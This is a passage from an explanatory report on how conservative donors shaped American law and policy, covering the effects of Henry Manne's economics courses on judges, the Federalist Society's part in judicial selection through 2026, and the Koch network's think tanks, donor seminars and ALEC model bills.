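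The economists compared judges who attended only with one another, because judges who never attended already differed from them before the course, both in how they ruled and in how their rulings were changing. For example, one judge might have taken the course in 1979 and another on the same court in 1984. If the first judge's votes against regulators rise from 60 to 75 per cent between 1977 and 1981, while the second's rise from 60 to 62, the estimated effect is 13 percentage points. This method removes fixed differences between judges and anything that affects a whole court in a given year. Courts assign most cases at random, so the two judges should also hear similar disputes.

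The comparison is fair only if the year a judge attended was unrelated to changes already under way in that judge's thinking. The queue for places makes this more plausible, because it pushed some applicants into later sessions. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend than Democratic ones, but party did not predict which year they attended.

The table gives the main estimates. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

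| Outcome after attending | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeals opinions, first six years | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.13 |
| Economics language, all later years included | +0.03 standard deviations | 0.10 |
| Appeals votes against labour agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency, first six years | +16 percentage points | 7 |
| The same votes, all later years included | +17 percentage points | 5 |
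| Convicted defendants sent to prison | +6 percentage points | 3 |
| Length of sentence | +20 per cent | about 11 |

Ash and colleagues scored each opinion by how close its vocabulary was to a list of economics terms such as "externality" and "transaction costs". The effect was strongest before 1987, when the ideas were newer to judges. Statistical language did not increase, so the judges seem to have picked up the concepts but not the econometrics.

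The result on sentencing is surprising because the course hardly touched criminal law. Economics could also have pushed judges to use prison less, since it is expensive and keeps people from working. The increase was clear for non-drug crimes, at 8 points, but smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes. The economists connect this difference to teachers like Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs, but the two estimates are too close together to establish that explanation.

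The regulatory result matters most to anyone judging the donors' investment, but it has real weaknesses. Votes against the agencies were already shifting in the three years before judges attended, which could mean that some judges signed up because their views were changing. The earlier shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments and the effect survives them, but the economists concede that they can't rule out this explanation. The results on both regulation and language also disappear if every case gets equal weight, instead of every judge's year. And judges in the data voted against these agencies 87 per cent of the time on average, which leaves little room for a rise of 16 points and makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

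The claims have also become more modest. Ash and colleagues (2017) reported in an early draft that the training predicted certain decisions better than a judge's party did. A later working paper listed greater leniency in antitrust rulings among its main findings. Neither claim is in the published abstract. The antitrust estimates come from about 100 cases and are mostly too noisy to interpret.

The claim that the course could account for 10 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism since the mid-1970s is likely to be quoted often, but it needs more caution. The economists multiply a 5-point effect on conservative votes in economic cases by the 40 per cent of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points out of a total rise of 20. But the 5-point estimate has a standard error of 7, so the true contribution could be zero.

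The design has limits that better data would not remove. It can't show how the judges who stayed away would have responded. It is poorly suited to measuring long-run effects, because the judges used for comparison eventually took the course too. It also can't separate the effect of the economics from the effects of what came with it, such as two weeks of meals with the teachers, follow-up mailings and invitations to further courses. Republican appointees who attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society later. Finally, the study can't establish whether the rulings got better. Other judges did not cite attendees' opinions more often afterwards, although the economists Baye and Wright, who looked only at antitrust, found in 2011 that parties were less likely to appeal the decisions of judges with this training.

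Cao, however, found in a study of federal trial courts that a judge's law school education predicted economic language in opinions, and that training after appointment did not. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Cao compares different judges, while Ash and colleagues follow the same judge over time and find an effect on language that fades. Together they suggest that paying law schools to teach economics had a more lasting effect on how judges write than the two-week course in Florida did. The course may still have been the better use of money for increasing votes against regulators, where the estimated effect did not fade.

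Critics on the left thought the study confirmed what they had long suspected. Jacobin's *Right-Wing Economics Courses Are Molding the US Judiciary* (2025) describes the influence as current, but the judges in the study took the course between 1976 and 1998.

### The dispute over private money

In January 1980 the *Washington Post* reported on its front page that big corporations were paying for the judges' seminars. The centre had 105 corporate contributors, including Exxon, Ford, General Motors and Pfizer. Companies like these almost always have cases in federal court, so a judge might accept a free fortnight at a resort from a company that later became a defendant in that judge's court.

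Several judges had already asked the federal judiciary's ethics committee whether they could attend. In August 1980 the committee answered in Advisory Opinion No. 67. It decided that free attendance was a gift, which judges had to disclose and could accept only if other applicants got the same terms. It also said judges should not attend if a funder was involved, or likely to be involved, in litigation related to the seminar's topics. That test works better for a seminar on asbestos claims than for a course on supply and demand, which is slightly relevant to almost every business case but directly relevant to very few.

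While the committee was deliberating, Manne agreed to stop using corporate gifts for the judges' direct expenses. Foundations without corporate ties would cover those, and corporate gifts would go to overheads and the courses for professors. This made it harder to say that Exxon had paid for a judge's dinner, but it did less about the underlying conflict, because corporate money for overheads frees other money for the judges' expenses. Butler says the ruling helped Manne, who could now tell hesitant judges that the judiciary had looked into the course and approved.

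A public-interest law clinic at Georgetown University then petitioned the judiciary to investigate, objecting as much to the teaching as to the funding. The clinic argued that most of the lecturers opposed nearly all regulation, and that the sponsors would profit if judges came to agree. Howard Markey, the judge who chaired the ethics committee, refused. He wrote to the clinic's Charles Halpern, a founder of the liberal public-interest law movement, that investigating a private educational institution would threaten academic freedom and the First Amendment. A spokesman for Chief Justice Warren Burger added that judges also went to seminars at Harvard and the Aspen Institute, and that nobody controlled which books they read.

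These are strong arguments against banning such courses, but weaker evidence that the courses were harmless. One judge told *Fortune* magazine in 1979 that he treated the teachers like expert witnesses and was just as sceptical of them. In a courtroom, though, the other side can cross-examine an expert and call its own, whereas nobody at the courses on Key Largo represented the Environmental Protection Agency.

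Manne's centre also described the course's effects differently to judges and to donors. Butler used to tell departing judges that if they did their job properly, few of their cases should come out differently. In its 1982 annual report, the centre quoted an appeals judge who felt the course had made him better able to decide an issue in half of his recent cases, and asked who could want stronger testimony. In 1989 another judge, Anthony Alaimo, wrote to the president of the Olin Foundation that teaching economics to federal judges would do the economy the most good at the lowest cost. The description given to donors was more accurate if Ash and colleagues are even roughly right about the votes on regulation.

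## The Federalist Society, new law firms and the selection of judges, 1982 to 2026

The Federalist Society started with students, whereas Henry Manne taught people who were already professors or judges. In the early 1980s a few conservative students at the law schools of Yale, Chicago, Harvard and Stanford, who disliked their professors' liberalism, began inviting speakers with other views. In 1982 they proposed a national conference at Yale, which became the society's first large event. The $15,000 it cost donors came from the Institute for Educational Affairs, a nonprofit supported by the Olin, Scaife, Smith Richardson, Earhart and JM foundations. Irving Kristol, who helped make the decision, later called it the best money the institute ever spent, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *A Federalist Solution*, an admiring account written for donors.

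About 200 students came. The speakers included Antonin Scalia, who later joined the Supreme Court, and Robert Bork, whose nomination to the Court the Senate rejected. The organisers then wrote a 15-page proposal for a permanent network, and within months they were raising money and opening chapters. They hired Eugene Meyer as executive director, and he still held the post almost three decades later, when the Society had a chapter at every accredited law school in the country and a yearly budget of about $11 million.

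Students, not donors, came up with the Federalist Society and designed it. They already had speakers, an audience and a grievance when they asked for money, so the foundations could see what they were backing. In 2003 the Olin Foundation's staff told its trustees that the Society had been one of the best investments the foundation had made. The staff were judging their own grants, but Muehlhauser found that both liberals and conservatives credit the Society with a very large part in the movement's rise.

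### Why people came to the debates

Officially, the Society mainly holds debates, lectures and conferences. It does not lobby, endorse nominees, bring lawsuits or publish position papers, though its members do all of these things. The founders expected that taking positions would set libertarians and social conservatives against each other, according to the Claremont Review of Books's review of Teles. Their caution helped in 2005, when members quarrelled bitterly over George W. Bush's nomination of Harriet Miers to the Supreme Court, because the Society had no official view to defend.

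Teles thinks the Society recruited students and lawyers to the movement, trained them, made conservative legal ideas respectable and built networks. A single event can do all four. Suppose a chapter invites a conservative professor to debate a liberal one on whether the president may fire the head of an independent agency. A student who keeps quiet in class comes and finds that thirty classmates agree with her. She asks a question, gets better at defending her view, and runs the chapter the following year. By taking part, the liberal professor treats the conservative position as worth answering. At dinner afterwards, one of the speakers mentions a judge who is looking for a clerk.

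Teles argues that the Federalist Society produced useful contacts because it did not aim at them directly. People came to its meetings, as they had come to Manne's courses, because the arguments were interesting. A donor who paid for receptions and job placement instead of such events would mostly attract people who wanted jobs.

The same reasoning explains why employers found membership useful. In the 1980s a student at a leading law school took a social risk by joining the Society, so the Reagan administration could treat membership as good evidence that an applicant was a committed conservative. Once membership helped people get jobs, ambitious students had a reason to join regardless of their beliefs. Teles accepts that the Society has its opportunists but maintains that most people still come for the ideas. His claim is plausible, though it rests largely on one successful organisation,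 which was also lucky to start when a sympathetic president had thousands of posts to fill.

The debates also changed what conservatives believed. In the 1970s most of them favoured judicial restraint, the view that judges should usually defer to legislatures. Many then argued that judges should follow the intentions of the Constitution's authors. After years of argument at Society conferences and among conservative scholars, they settled on original meaning, which is how readers would have understood the text when it was adopted. Following either the intentions or the original meaning is called originalism. A judge who follows original meaning may have to strike down many laws, so original meaning was more useful than restraint to lawyers who wanted to win cases.

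### Law firms with their own clients

The new law firms wanted judges to strike laws down. Clint Bolick and William "Chip" Mellor, who had both worked for the conservative firms of the 1970s, founded the Institute for Justice in 1991. The earlier firms had mostly filed briefs in other people's cases. Bolick and Mellor looked for their own clients whom the public would like, following the Horowitz report's advice to put conservatives on the side of the underdog.

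The firm became known for representing Black hairdressers and taxi drivers whom licensing rules had kept out of work. These cases were easy to explain to journalists. They also showed the government protecting established businesses from poorer competitors, which made it hard to call the firm a front for business.

The Institute for Justice lost its most famous case, *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed a Connecticut city to take people's homes for a private development. The institute had persuaded the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to file a brief on the homeowners' side, and Bernie Sanders, then the only socialist in Congress, attacked the Court for failing to protect private property. Most of what the case achieved came outside court, so a donor who counted only court victories would have missed it. More than forty states tightened their laws on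 such takings, though some of the new laws had little effect.

The Center for Individual Rights, which opened in 1989, put less effort into finding sympathetic clients and publicity than the Institute for Justice did. Like the institute, it kept its distance from business and insisted on running its own cases. It also asked courts to extend existing rights to new groups. In *Rosenberger v. University of Virginia* (1995), it persuaded the Supreme Court that a public university could not deny a religious student group the funding it gave to other groups. It opposed affirmative action by arguing that the Constitution is colour-blind, an argument liberals had once used against segregation.

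According to Teles, none of the 1970s firms came close to these two firms' record of winning important precedents. Southworth lists ten of the best-known rulings of the Supreme Court under John Roberts, chief justice since 2005, and traces all of them to campaigns by legal advocacy groups. The rulings include those that ended the constitutional right to abortion, barred race-conscious university admissions and stopped judges from deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. However, the list omits campaigns that failed, and each campaign on it needed five justices willing to agree.

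### How an argument about guns reached the Supreme Court

*Understanding Federalist Society Network Influence*, the opening chapter of Amanda Hollis-Brusky's book *Ideas with Consequences* (2015), explains how a debating society could affect what those justices wrote. Unlike legislators, judges have to publish reasons that other lawyers will accept. A judge who wants to abandon an established rule therefore needs a respectable argument, and it helps if scholars have already worked one out. Hollis-Brusky quotes the law professor Jack Balkin's observation that a legal argument moves faster from "positively loony" to "positively thinkable" when powerful people are willing to make it.

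She calls the Society a "political epistemic network", meaning a group of experts who share beliefs, try to turn them into policy, and place their own members in positions of power. When she wrote, the Society had more than 40,000 members and affiliates, about a quarter of them students. By her count, academics made up 37 per cent of the speakers at its national meetings from 1982 to 2011, federal judges 13 per cent and executive branch officials 10 per cent. Academics who developed legal arguments therefore regularly met judges and officials who could use them.

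Her book covers four areas of law: campaign finance, the powers of the states, Congress's power over commerce, and guns. Gun law is the easiest to trace. The Second Amendment refers both to a "well regulated Militia" and to "the right of the people to keep and bear Arms". For decades after a 1939 Supreme Court decision, federal judges mostly thought that the amendment protected state militias and gave private gun owners no rights of their own.

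From the 1980s a growing number of law professors argued that this was a historical mistake. One of them was Nelson Lund, who had led the Society's student chapter at Chicago and later chaired its Second Amendment subcommittee, according to his curriculum vitae. In 1997 Justice Clarence Thomas cited this scholarship in a separate opinion and suggested that the Court might one day take up the question. In 2003 three libertarian lawyers, one of them from the Institute for Justice, sued over the handgun ban in Washington, D.C. The National Rifle Association at first thought the case too risky.

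They won in 2008, when the Court held in *District of Columbia v. Heller* that the amendment protects an individual right. Scalia, who had spoken at the Yale conference 26 years earlier, wrote the majority opinion. He argued from how people used the words in the eighteenth century and cited scholars including Eugene Volokh, a frequent speaker at Society events. Two years later the Court applied the same right to a similar ban in Chicago. A few decades before, few mainstream thinkers had believed that such a right still existed, according to *Join the Argument*, the Washington Examiner's review of Hollis-Brusky's book.

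It is hard to say how much of this the Society caused. The National Rifle Association, which had millions of members, had promoted the same reading for years. Some liberal scholars had also come to accept it, including Sanford Levinson, who wrote in 1989 that his colleagues avoided the amendment because they found it embarrassing. The Society's clearest contribution was to give the argument's supporters a place to develop it and an audience that included judges.

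*It's the Network* (Hollis-Brusky, 2013) examined 12 Supreme Court decisions on federalism and the separation of powers from 1983 to 2001. Federalist Society members' ideas appeared most in the opinions that moved furthest from existing doctrine. Hollis-Brusky's theory predicts this, because judges who depart from precedent have to find their reasons elsewhere. But justices who had already made up their minds would need such reasons too, so the pattern can't show that the ideas changed any votes.

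John McGinnis, a conservative law professor, agrees that ideas refined at Federalist Society conferences reached the Supreme Court's opinions. But in *The Most Influential Legal Organization*, published in Law & Liberty, he complains that Hollis-Brusky's *Ideas with Consequences* sometimes neglects the intellectual side of the story. She and Teles disagree about why the movement's beliefs changed. Hollis-Brusky treats such a network's beliefs as largely strategic, adjusted when others would serve its goals better. Teles thinks conservatives changed their minds because they took ideas seriously and lost arguments to one another. The move from judicial restraint to original meaning fits both accounts, since the new theory was easier to defend in a seminar and also suited a movement that was gaining judges.

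### How a lawyer becomes a federal judge

The president nominates federal judges, the Senate confirms them by a simple majority, and they serve for life. A president therefore has to predict how a lawyer of 45 will rule at 75. Republicans have sometimes predicted badly. George H. W. Bush, for example, appointed David Souter to the Supreme Court in 1990, and Souter usually voted with its liberals.

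A future judge usually begins with a clerkship, a year or so spent researching cases and drafting opinions for a sitting judge. Judges choose clerks partly on recommendations from professors and former clerks they trust, so it helps a student to have met such people at a Federalist Society chapter dinner. The connection between judge and clerk can last for decades. Fischer reports in *Kavanaugh's Chambers Are a Big Pipeline for Trump Circuit Judges* that many of President Trump's appointees to the appeals courts once clerked for Brett Kavanaugh.

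Ambitious conservatives often move next to the Justice Department, the White House counsel's office, or the office of a state solicitor general, who argues the state's most important appeals. In these jobs they have to take public positions on controversial cases, and a president's advisers can learn more about them from that than from years of work for corporate clients.

When a judgeship opens, White House lawyers read what the candidates have written, ask people they trust about them, and interview the best ones. The nominee then completes a long Senate questionnaire about past cases, speeches and memberships. Justice Department lawyers check the answers against decades of records, because an omission can defeat a nomination. The Senate Judiciary Committee holds a hearing and votes, and then the full Senate decides whether to confirm the nominee.

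In 2016 Trump made part of this process public. Scalia died that February, and Senate Republicans refused to consider Barack Obama's choice to replace him. Many conservatives did not trust Trump, so he published a list of 11 people he might appoint and later added 10 more. The Society and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, did much to shape the first list, according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside Trump's judicial machine as he takes tighter control of nominations* (2026). Leonard Leo, then the Society's executive vice president, was the central figure. He helped Trump choose Neil Gorsuch, who was on the longer list, and Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, whom Trump added to it in 2017.

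Critics said that Trump had outsourced the selection of his judges to a private club. Don McGahn, his first White House counsel, replied in a speech quoted by the Constitutional Accountability Center that he had been a member of the Federalist Society since law school, so "it seems like it's been in-sourced." Ilya Shapiro, who has led one of the Society's practice groups, writes in the Washington Examiner's *The state of the conservative legal movement is strong* that the Society has never had a committee or programme that compiles lists or recommends judges, and that McGahn ran the selection in any case.

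Shapiro is probably right about the organisation, but its critics are mostly interested in the people. Leo had spent more than two decades at the Society getting to know conservative lawyers, and that knowledge made him valuable to a president. If Teles is right about by-products, the Society did not need a committee on judges, because its events already let people like Leo and McGahn see which lawyers were able and reliable.

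Leo and McGahn also depended on Mitch McConnell, the Senate majority leader. KEYT names the three men as the people who steered judicial appointments in Trump's first term. McConnell's Republican majority had almost stopped confirming judges in Obama's last two years, so Trump inherited 119 vacancies, according to Brookings' *Trump's judicial appointment pace is unlikely to match his first term record*. The Society could supply people to fill those seats.

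### Leonard Leo's other organisations

Leo also worked with groups that campaign for and against judicial nominees. The best known is the Judicial Crisis Network, a 501(c)(4) that bought advertisements against Obama's nominee in 2016 and said it would spend $10 million to support Gorsuch. The Society stayed out of these campaigns and kept its reputation as a place for debate. *We Don't Talk About Leonard* (Kroll, Bernstein and colleagues, 2023) describes these organisations together as a machine that remade the American legal system. Defenders of the Society object to treating them as one, since most of the Society's members come to hear debates and have no part in the advertising.

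In August 2022 the New York Times, ProPublica and The Lever reported that Barre Seid, a Chicago manufacturer of electrical equipment, had given about $1.6 billion to the Marble Freedom Trust, a 501(c)(4) that Leo chairs. It may be the largest known gift to a political advocacy group in American history. Seid gave the trust his company's shares shortly before another firm bought the company. He could not deduct the gift, but the trust did not owe the tax that he would have owed on the sale. ProPublica and The Lever estimated that this saved up to $400 million.

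The gift would have covered the Federalist Society's annual budget, at its level of about 2011, for more than 140 years. The sale closed in March 2021, about five months after the Senate confirmed Barrett, so the gift came too late to explain the conservative majority on the Supreme Court. The Society had trained and connected the lawyers with far smaller sums, and Seid's money went to a man who was already famous for his work with those lawyers.

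### How members vote

In a 2009 article, Nancy Scherer and Banks Miller compared votes on the federal appeals courts and found that Federalist Society members voted more conservatively than Republican appointees who had not joined. Comparing members with other Republican appointees is sensible, because they would look conservative next to any group that included many Democrats.

It is much harder to show that the Society made its members more conservative. Suppose members vote conservatively in 66 per cent of disputed cases and other Republican appointees in 58 per cent. The 8-point gap could come from years of debates and friendships, or equally from the most conservative students being the most likely to join. Ash and colleagues could compare judges' votes before and after Manne's course, but lawyers who joined the Society at 23 and became judges at 45 have no judicial votes from before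 they joined.

Membership helps a president predict a judge's votes whichever explanation is correct, but the difference matters more to a donor. If the debates changed people's views, the donor's money produced conservative lawyers. If they only brought existing conservatives together, the money paid for information about who those lawyers were, which had been scarce when George H. W. Bush chose Souter.

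The Society usually replies to such findings that it takes no positions and does not tell anyone how to rule. But Steven Calabresi, one of its founders, told Hollis-Brusky that he wanted a network of alumni who had been "shaped in a particular way". He thought it fair to say that those who went into government had tended to push policy in a libertarian and conservative direction.

### The Society's standing in 2026

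Trump attacked Leo and the Society in 2025, but most of his judicial nominees still come from the Society's circles. *Trump's First Judicial Nominees Have Federalist Society Ties* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) found that the first five nominees of his second term all reported being members and had joined in law school or early in their careers. The Gavel (2026), a legal newsletter, used the Society's website to show that all but one of his confirmed appeals judges had appeared at a Society event by May 2026. Appearing at an event is a looser tie than membership, because liberals also speak at the Society's debates.

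The exception was Emil Bove, formerly one of Trump's personal lawyers. After his nomination, even Bove discussed his experience and judicial philosophy with the Society's president, Sheldon Gilbert.

The White House counsel's office now runs the selection of judges, and Trump takes more interest in it than before. His outside advisers include Mike Davis, who founded the Article III Project. One person familiar with the process told the Washington Examiner that about 80 per cent of the nominees could have come from the first term. Michael Fragoso, once McConnell's chief counsel, said that the able young conservative lawyers all belong to the Society, which leaves a president few candidates outside it.

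The remaining difference is that personal and political ties to Trump now count for more. Fragoso sees a "slight preference" for lawyers who have worked for the president, and describes the nominees as serious constitutionalists. The liberal Alliance for Justice, in *New Report Shows Disturbing Trends in Trump's Reshaping of the Judiciary* (2026), says loyalty to Trump seems to be a prerequisite. Ties to Leo also remain an issue in the Senate. Bublé (2026) reported in *Trump's 8th Circ. Pick Pressed On Leonard Leo Ties* that an appeals court nominee who had represented Trump faced questions in April 2026 about groups linked to Leo.

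Another of the older investments, George Mason's law school, where Manne was once dean, is still producing judges. In his second term, Trump has chosen more judges from among its graduates than from those of any other law school, according to Bloomberg Government's *George Mason Tops Harvard, Yale as Trump Judge Law School Source* (2026). The lead rests on small numbers, with three graduates confirmed in 2025 and two more nominated by early 2026.

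On December 2, 2026, the Senate confirmed Trump's 300th judge, counting both terms, according to *Trump Has 300 Judges. The Senate Is Still Confirming More* (Global Rift, 2026). More than 230 of them date from his first term. He has appointed judges more slowly since returning to office, mainly because fewer have retired, and he inherited only 50 vacancies. *Leave no nominee behind* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the White House urged Republican senators the day before the vote to confirm all of his remaining nominees. Democrats take control of the Senate on January 3, 2027, and will then be able to reject any Trump nominee, including Federalist Society members.

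## The Koch network: from think tanks to elections, 1970s to 2026

Charles Koch began with scholars and students, as Hayek had advised liberals to do, and took about thirty years to move into elections. The donors behind the conservative legal movement could mostly stay out of elections, because a judge with life tenure needs good arguments but does not have to win votes. Most of what Koch wanted required legislators' votes, so his network added state organisers and campaign advertising to its original seminars and think tanks.

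### Policy change as a production line

Richard Fink, an economist who became Koch's main adviser, explained how the parts were meant to fit together in a 1996 essay for donors, *The Structure of Social Change*, which the Institute for Humane Studies republished in 2012. Universities, think tanks and activist groups each told donors they were the best investment. Fink thought many of their claims, and many of the criticisms of them, were valid. Universities produce the big ideas, but results can take decades and scholars mostly write for one another. Think tanks produce proposals that Congress can use, but they were already publishing more than anyone could read, and too many measured success in inches of press coverage. Activists get policies adopted, but working in coalitions can make them too ready to compromise.

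Fink based his way of combining universities, think tanks and activist groups on Hayek's theory of production. Robinson Crusoe catches fish by hand until he has saved enough food to spend time making a net. The net isn't food, but it lets him catch more fish than he could by hand. A modern economy has many such stages, each using what the previous one made. In Fink's version, university theories are the raw material, think tanks turn them into policies, and activist groups put the policies into terms that citizens can act on. A donor who pays for only one stage may get theories that nobody applies, or activists with little to propose.

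The main Koch organisations fit this scheme fairly well. The Institute for Humane Studies, founded in 1961 by a former Volker Fund employee, looks for libertarian students and helps them become scholars. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that Koch co-founded in the 1970s, belongs to the middle stage. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University falls between the two, since its economists work at a university but write largely for officials. According to Fink's biography, he and Koch founded the center in 1978.

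For the last stage, Fink co-founded Citizens for a Sound Economy in 1984, alongside a charitable foundation. In 2003 the foundation became Americans for Prosperity Foundation. Fink, David Koch and Art Pope, who owned a chain of discount stores in North Carolina, set up Americans for Prosperity as its advocacy partner.

The comparison with manufacturing leaves out how producers find out what people want. If nobody likes fish, the price falls and the net-maker goes out of business. Citizens don't buy policies from Americans for Prosperity, and the donor pays at every stage, so the network can spend years producing policies that only the donor wants. Fink described the final product as change that increases citizens' well-being, but gave no way to check whether it does.

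KochDocs, an archive run by critics of the network, notes that the essay also omits Koch's financing of politicians, whom his advocacy groups then press to adopt the policies. Fink was writing in a magazine for charitable donors, which may explain why he left elections out. By the 2010s, elections were a major part of the network's activity.

### The donor seminars

In 2003 Charles Koch began holding private seminars for other wealthy people, usually twice a year at a resort. Fewer than twenty came to the first, and within about a decade several hundred were taking part. *When Political Mega-Donors Join Forces* (Hertel-Fernandez, Skocpol and Sclar, 2018) argues that research on individual billionaires misses groups like this one, whose members work together for years.

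Guests heard speakers and reports on the network's work, then made pledges, usually of at least $100,000 a year. Most of the money went into central funds, and the network's staff decided which groups would get it. In the Democracy Alliance, the liberal equivalent, members chose for themselves from a list of recommended groups.

From 2011 the main fund was Freedom Partners, which was legally a trade association. Like a 501(c)(4), a trade association can spend money on politics without publicly naming its members. Politico reported in 2013 that Freedom Partners had raised $256 million in its first year and given away $236 million. Nearly half of that money went to the Center to Protect Patient Rights, which made grants of its own. Americans for Prosperity received about $32 million, and the 60 Plus Association, a conservative group for older people, received about $16 million.

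Pooling the money let the staff plan several years ahead, close failing groups and move their budgets elsewhere. It also meant that a donor who disliked a grant could do little except stop pledging. In January 2015 the network told its donors that it planned to spend $889 million over the next two years. That sum included research and education, though journalists often treated it as a campaign budget.

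### A staff in the states

Money on this scale paid for a permanent staff outside Washington, which most political donors don't have. *The Koch Network and Republican Party Extremism* (Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez, 2016) traced how the organisations around both parties had changed since 2000. By 2015 Americans for Prosperity had about 500 paid employees, including paid directors in 34 states, which together had roughly four fifths of the American population. The Republican Party's own committees controlled about half of the money held by the conservative organisations in the study in 2002, but about 30 per cent in 2014.

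Americans for Prosperity kept its state directors on between elections to lobby legislators and organise volunteers, whereas a super PAC can disappear the day after an election. The directors answered to the national office, and the volunteers did not choose them. This made the group more like a company with branches than like the older American associations whose local members elected their leaders.

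Most of the directors whose careers the two political scientists could trace had worked for Republican campaigns, officials or party bodies before they joined, and many later went back. Farrell, who interviewed the pair during the 2016 presidential primaries, named two people who had recently left the Koch network for Republican campaigns. Corey Lewandowski, once the group's director in New Hampshire, was running Donald Trump's campaign, and Marc Short had left Freedom Partners for Marco Rubio's.

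Skocpol and Hertel-Fernandez conclude that the network was pulling the Republican Party sharply to the right on economic policy. The staffing figures fit that conclusion, but they would look much the same if the party had been shaping the network, since most of the directors first gained their experience in the party. Lewandowski's career is also some evidence against the idea that former employees carry the donors' views with them, because he worked for Trump, who campaigned against the free trade that the Kochs supported.

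### Model bills

The Koch network did not have to write many draft laws for state legislators, because the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) supplied them. Conservative activists founded ALEC in 1973, and it brings legislators and companies together to write model bills that members can introduce in their own states. Koch's company has long been a member and has had a seat on ALEC's private-sector board, but Pfizer, AT&T and UPS have too, so ALEC is better described as an ally of the network than as part of it.

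*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez 2014) describes how ALEC works. About 2,000 state legislators, mostly Republicans and nearly a third of the national total, each paid $50 a year for membership. Companies paid between $7,000 and $25,000, which was tax-deductible. Task forces of legislators and companies drafted the bills, and ALEC's board approved them. According to the minutes of ALEC's meetings, companies sometimes killed drafts that most of the legislators in the room wanted, although ALEC maintained that legislators had the last word. Good Authority's *ALEC has tremendous influence in state legislatures. Here's why* reports that ALEC calls itself a nonpartisan partnership and that its critics call it a stealth lobbyist.

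Enron's use of ALEC in the 1990s shows what a company could get for its dues. Enron wanted to trade electricity across state lines, but state law restricted this. It joined ALEC's energy task force, where Koch Industries had the same goal, and the task force produced a model bill and accompanying research papers. In 1997 Enron paid for much of ALEC's annual meeting, and its chairman, Kenneth Lay, gave the welcoming speech. By 2000, 24 states had deregulated electricity to some degree. Enron got only part of what it wanted in Oregon, but it could still succeed in other states, an advantage an early ALEC director described to reporters as having "50 shots".

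Legislators used the bills because they had little help. Gene Whisnant, a Republican in Oregon's lower house, had his wife working half-time and an aide three days a week. For $50 he got hundreds of finished bills and experts who would testify for them. Hertel-Fernandez tested whether this pattern was general, using ALEC's own list of 231 model bills that states had enacted in 1995. His model predicts that a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy would pass about 14 ALEC bills in a year, and one whose legislators spent the most time would pass about two. This is evidence against the view that interest groups do best in full-time, well-staffed legislatures, where seats are worth more and campaigns cost more. But the data cover 49 states in one year, and the list came from ALEC, which was using its successes to recruit members.

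ALEC had two newer allies in the states. The State Policy Network is an association of free-market think tanks, whose staff can publish a study of a bill and testify for the bill. Americans for Prosperity can organize phone calls and rallies. In his dissertation, *Whose Bills?* (2016), Hertel-Fernandez treats the three together as the infrastructure behind state campaigns against public-sector unions and the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law.

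### Finding the copied text

For the dissertation, Hertel-Fernandez and a colleague, Konstantin Kashin, also searched state law directly for ALEC's wording instead of relying on ALEC's own list. They compared nearly 1,000 model bills with about 2.4 million bills and resolutions from the mid-1990s to 2013. Many of the model bills came from a leak, and Hertel-Fernandez found others in state libraries and an archive of tobacco company documents.

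A computer program first removed punctuation and common words such as "about" from all of the text, and cut the remaining words to their stems. The phrase "compensation to public employees" becomes something like "compens public employe". The program then listed every run of two or three stems, here "compens public", "public employe" and all three together, and measured how many of these runs a state bill shared with each model. It also estimated what subjects each bill covered.

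Two bills about unions will share some phrases even if they were written independently, so the researchers had to train the program to recognize how much overlap suggested copying. They gave it 312 model bills from two progressive groups as examples of legislation that did not come from ALEC. They also dropped any state bill that shared fewer than ten pairs of word stems with an ALEC model.

Some of the matches are almost certainly copies. A 2013 Arizona bill to stop public employers from paying staff for union work repeats two sentences from its model word for word. A 2011 Wisconsin bill on school vouchers for children with disabilities follows its model more loosely, with changes such as "student with special needs" to "child with a disability".

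*Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* (Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin) counts 10,370 bills introduced and 1,573 enacted between 1995 and 2013 that drew on ALEC's model bills. These were about 0.8 per cent of all bills introduced and 0.7 per cent of all bills enacted. The table gives the counts for some subjects.

| Subject | ALEC models | Bills introduced | Bills enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
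| Health care | 116 | 2,839 | 427 |
| Education | 91 | 2,065 | 414 |
| Agriculture, energy and environment | 113 | 734 | 167 |
| Criminal justice | 120 | 557 | 64 |
| Guns | 12 | 322 | 30 |
| Labour unions | 33 | 373 | 15 |
| Voting and elections | 16 | 46 | 5 |

Health care and education accounted for more than half of the laws states enacted from ALEC's model bills. The gun and voting bills for which ALEC became notorious accounted for about 2 per cent.

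The enacted total comes to about 83 laws a year, a little below the 100 or so that ALEC has claimed. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not get enacted laws from eight states, including Virginia and Indiana, which were among the states that used ALEC's bills most in 1995. The method also misses bills that legislators rewrote thoroughly. Tommy Thompson, a former governor of Wisconsin, recalled taking ideas home from ALEC meetings as a young legislator and disguising them "a little bit".

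A share of under 1 per cent can still be important, because most state laws are about minor matters and a single bill on union bargaining can matter more than hundreds of them. Among bills introduced, the share rose from about 0.5 per cent in 1995 to 1.3 per cent in 2010 and then fell. Hertel-Fernandez links the fall to the bad publicity that drove several companies out of ALEC, which is plausible, though his data cover only three years after the peak.

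Copied wording is better evidence of where a law's text came from than of ALEC's influence. Hertel-Fernandez assumes that without ALEC the same legislators would have written different laws, and he acknowledges that nobody can test this. A conservative legislator who already wanted to limit union dues may have used ALEC's text only to save drafting time. ALEC has also copied from states. Florida passed its "stand your ground" law, which widened the right to kill in self-defence, before ALEC adopted a model bill based on it, so ALEC's contribution was to spread the idea to other states.

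The two researchers also report that enacting these bills lowered states' top income tax rates and raised inequality. The tax effect is believable, since many of the model bills are about taxes. The inequality effect should be treated with more caution, because states that pass many ALEC bills tend to pass other conservative laws at the same time.

### Who controls the scholars

Fink's production line depends on universities and think tanks that people outside the network find credible. The donors also wanted some assurance about what they were paying for, and this twice led to a public dispute.

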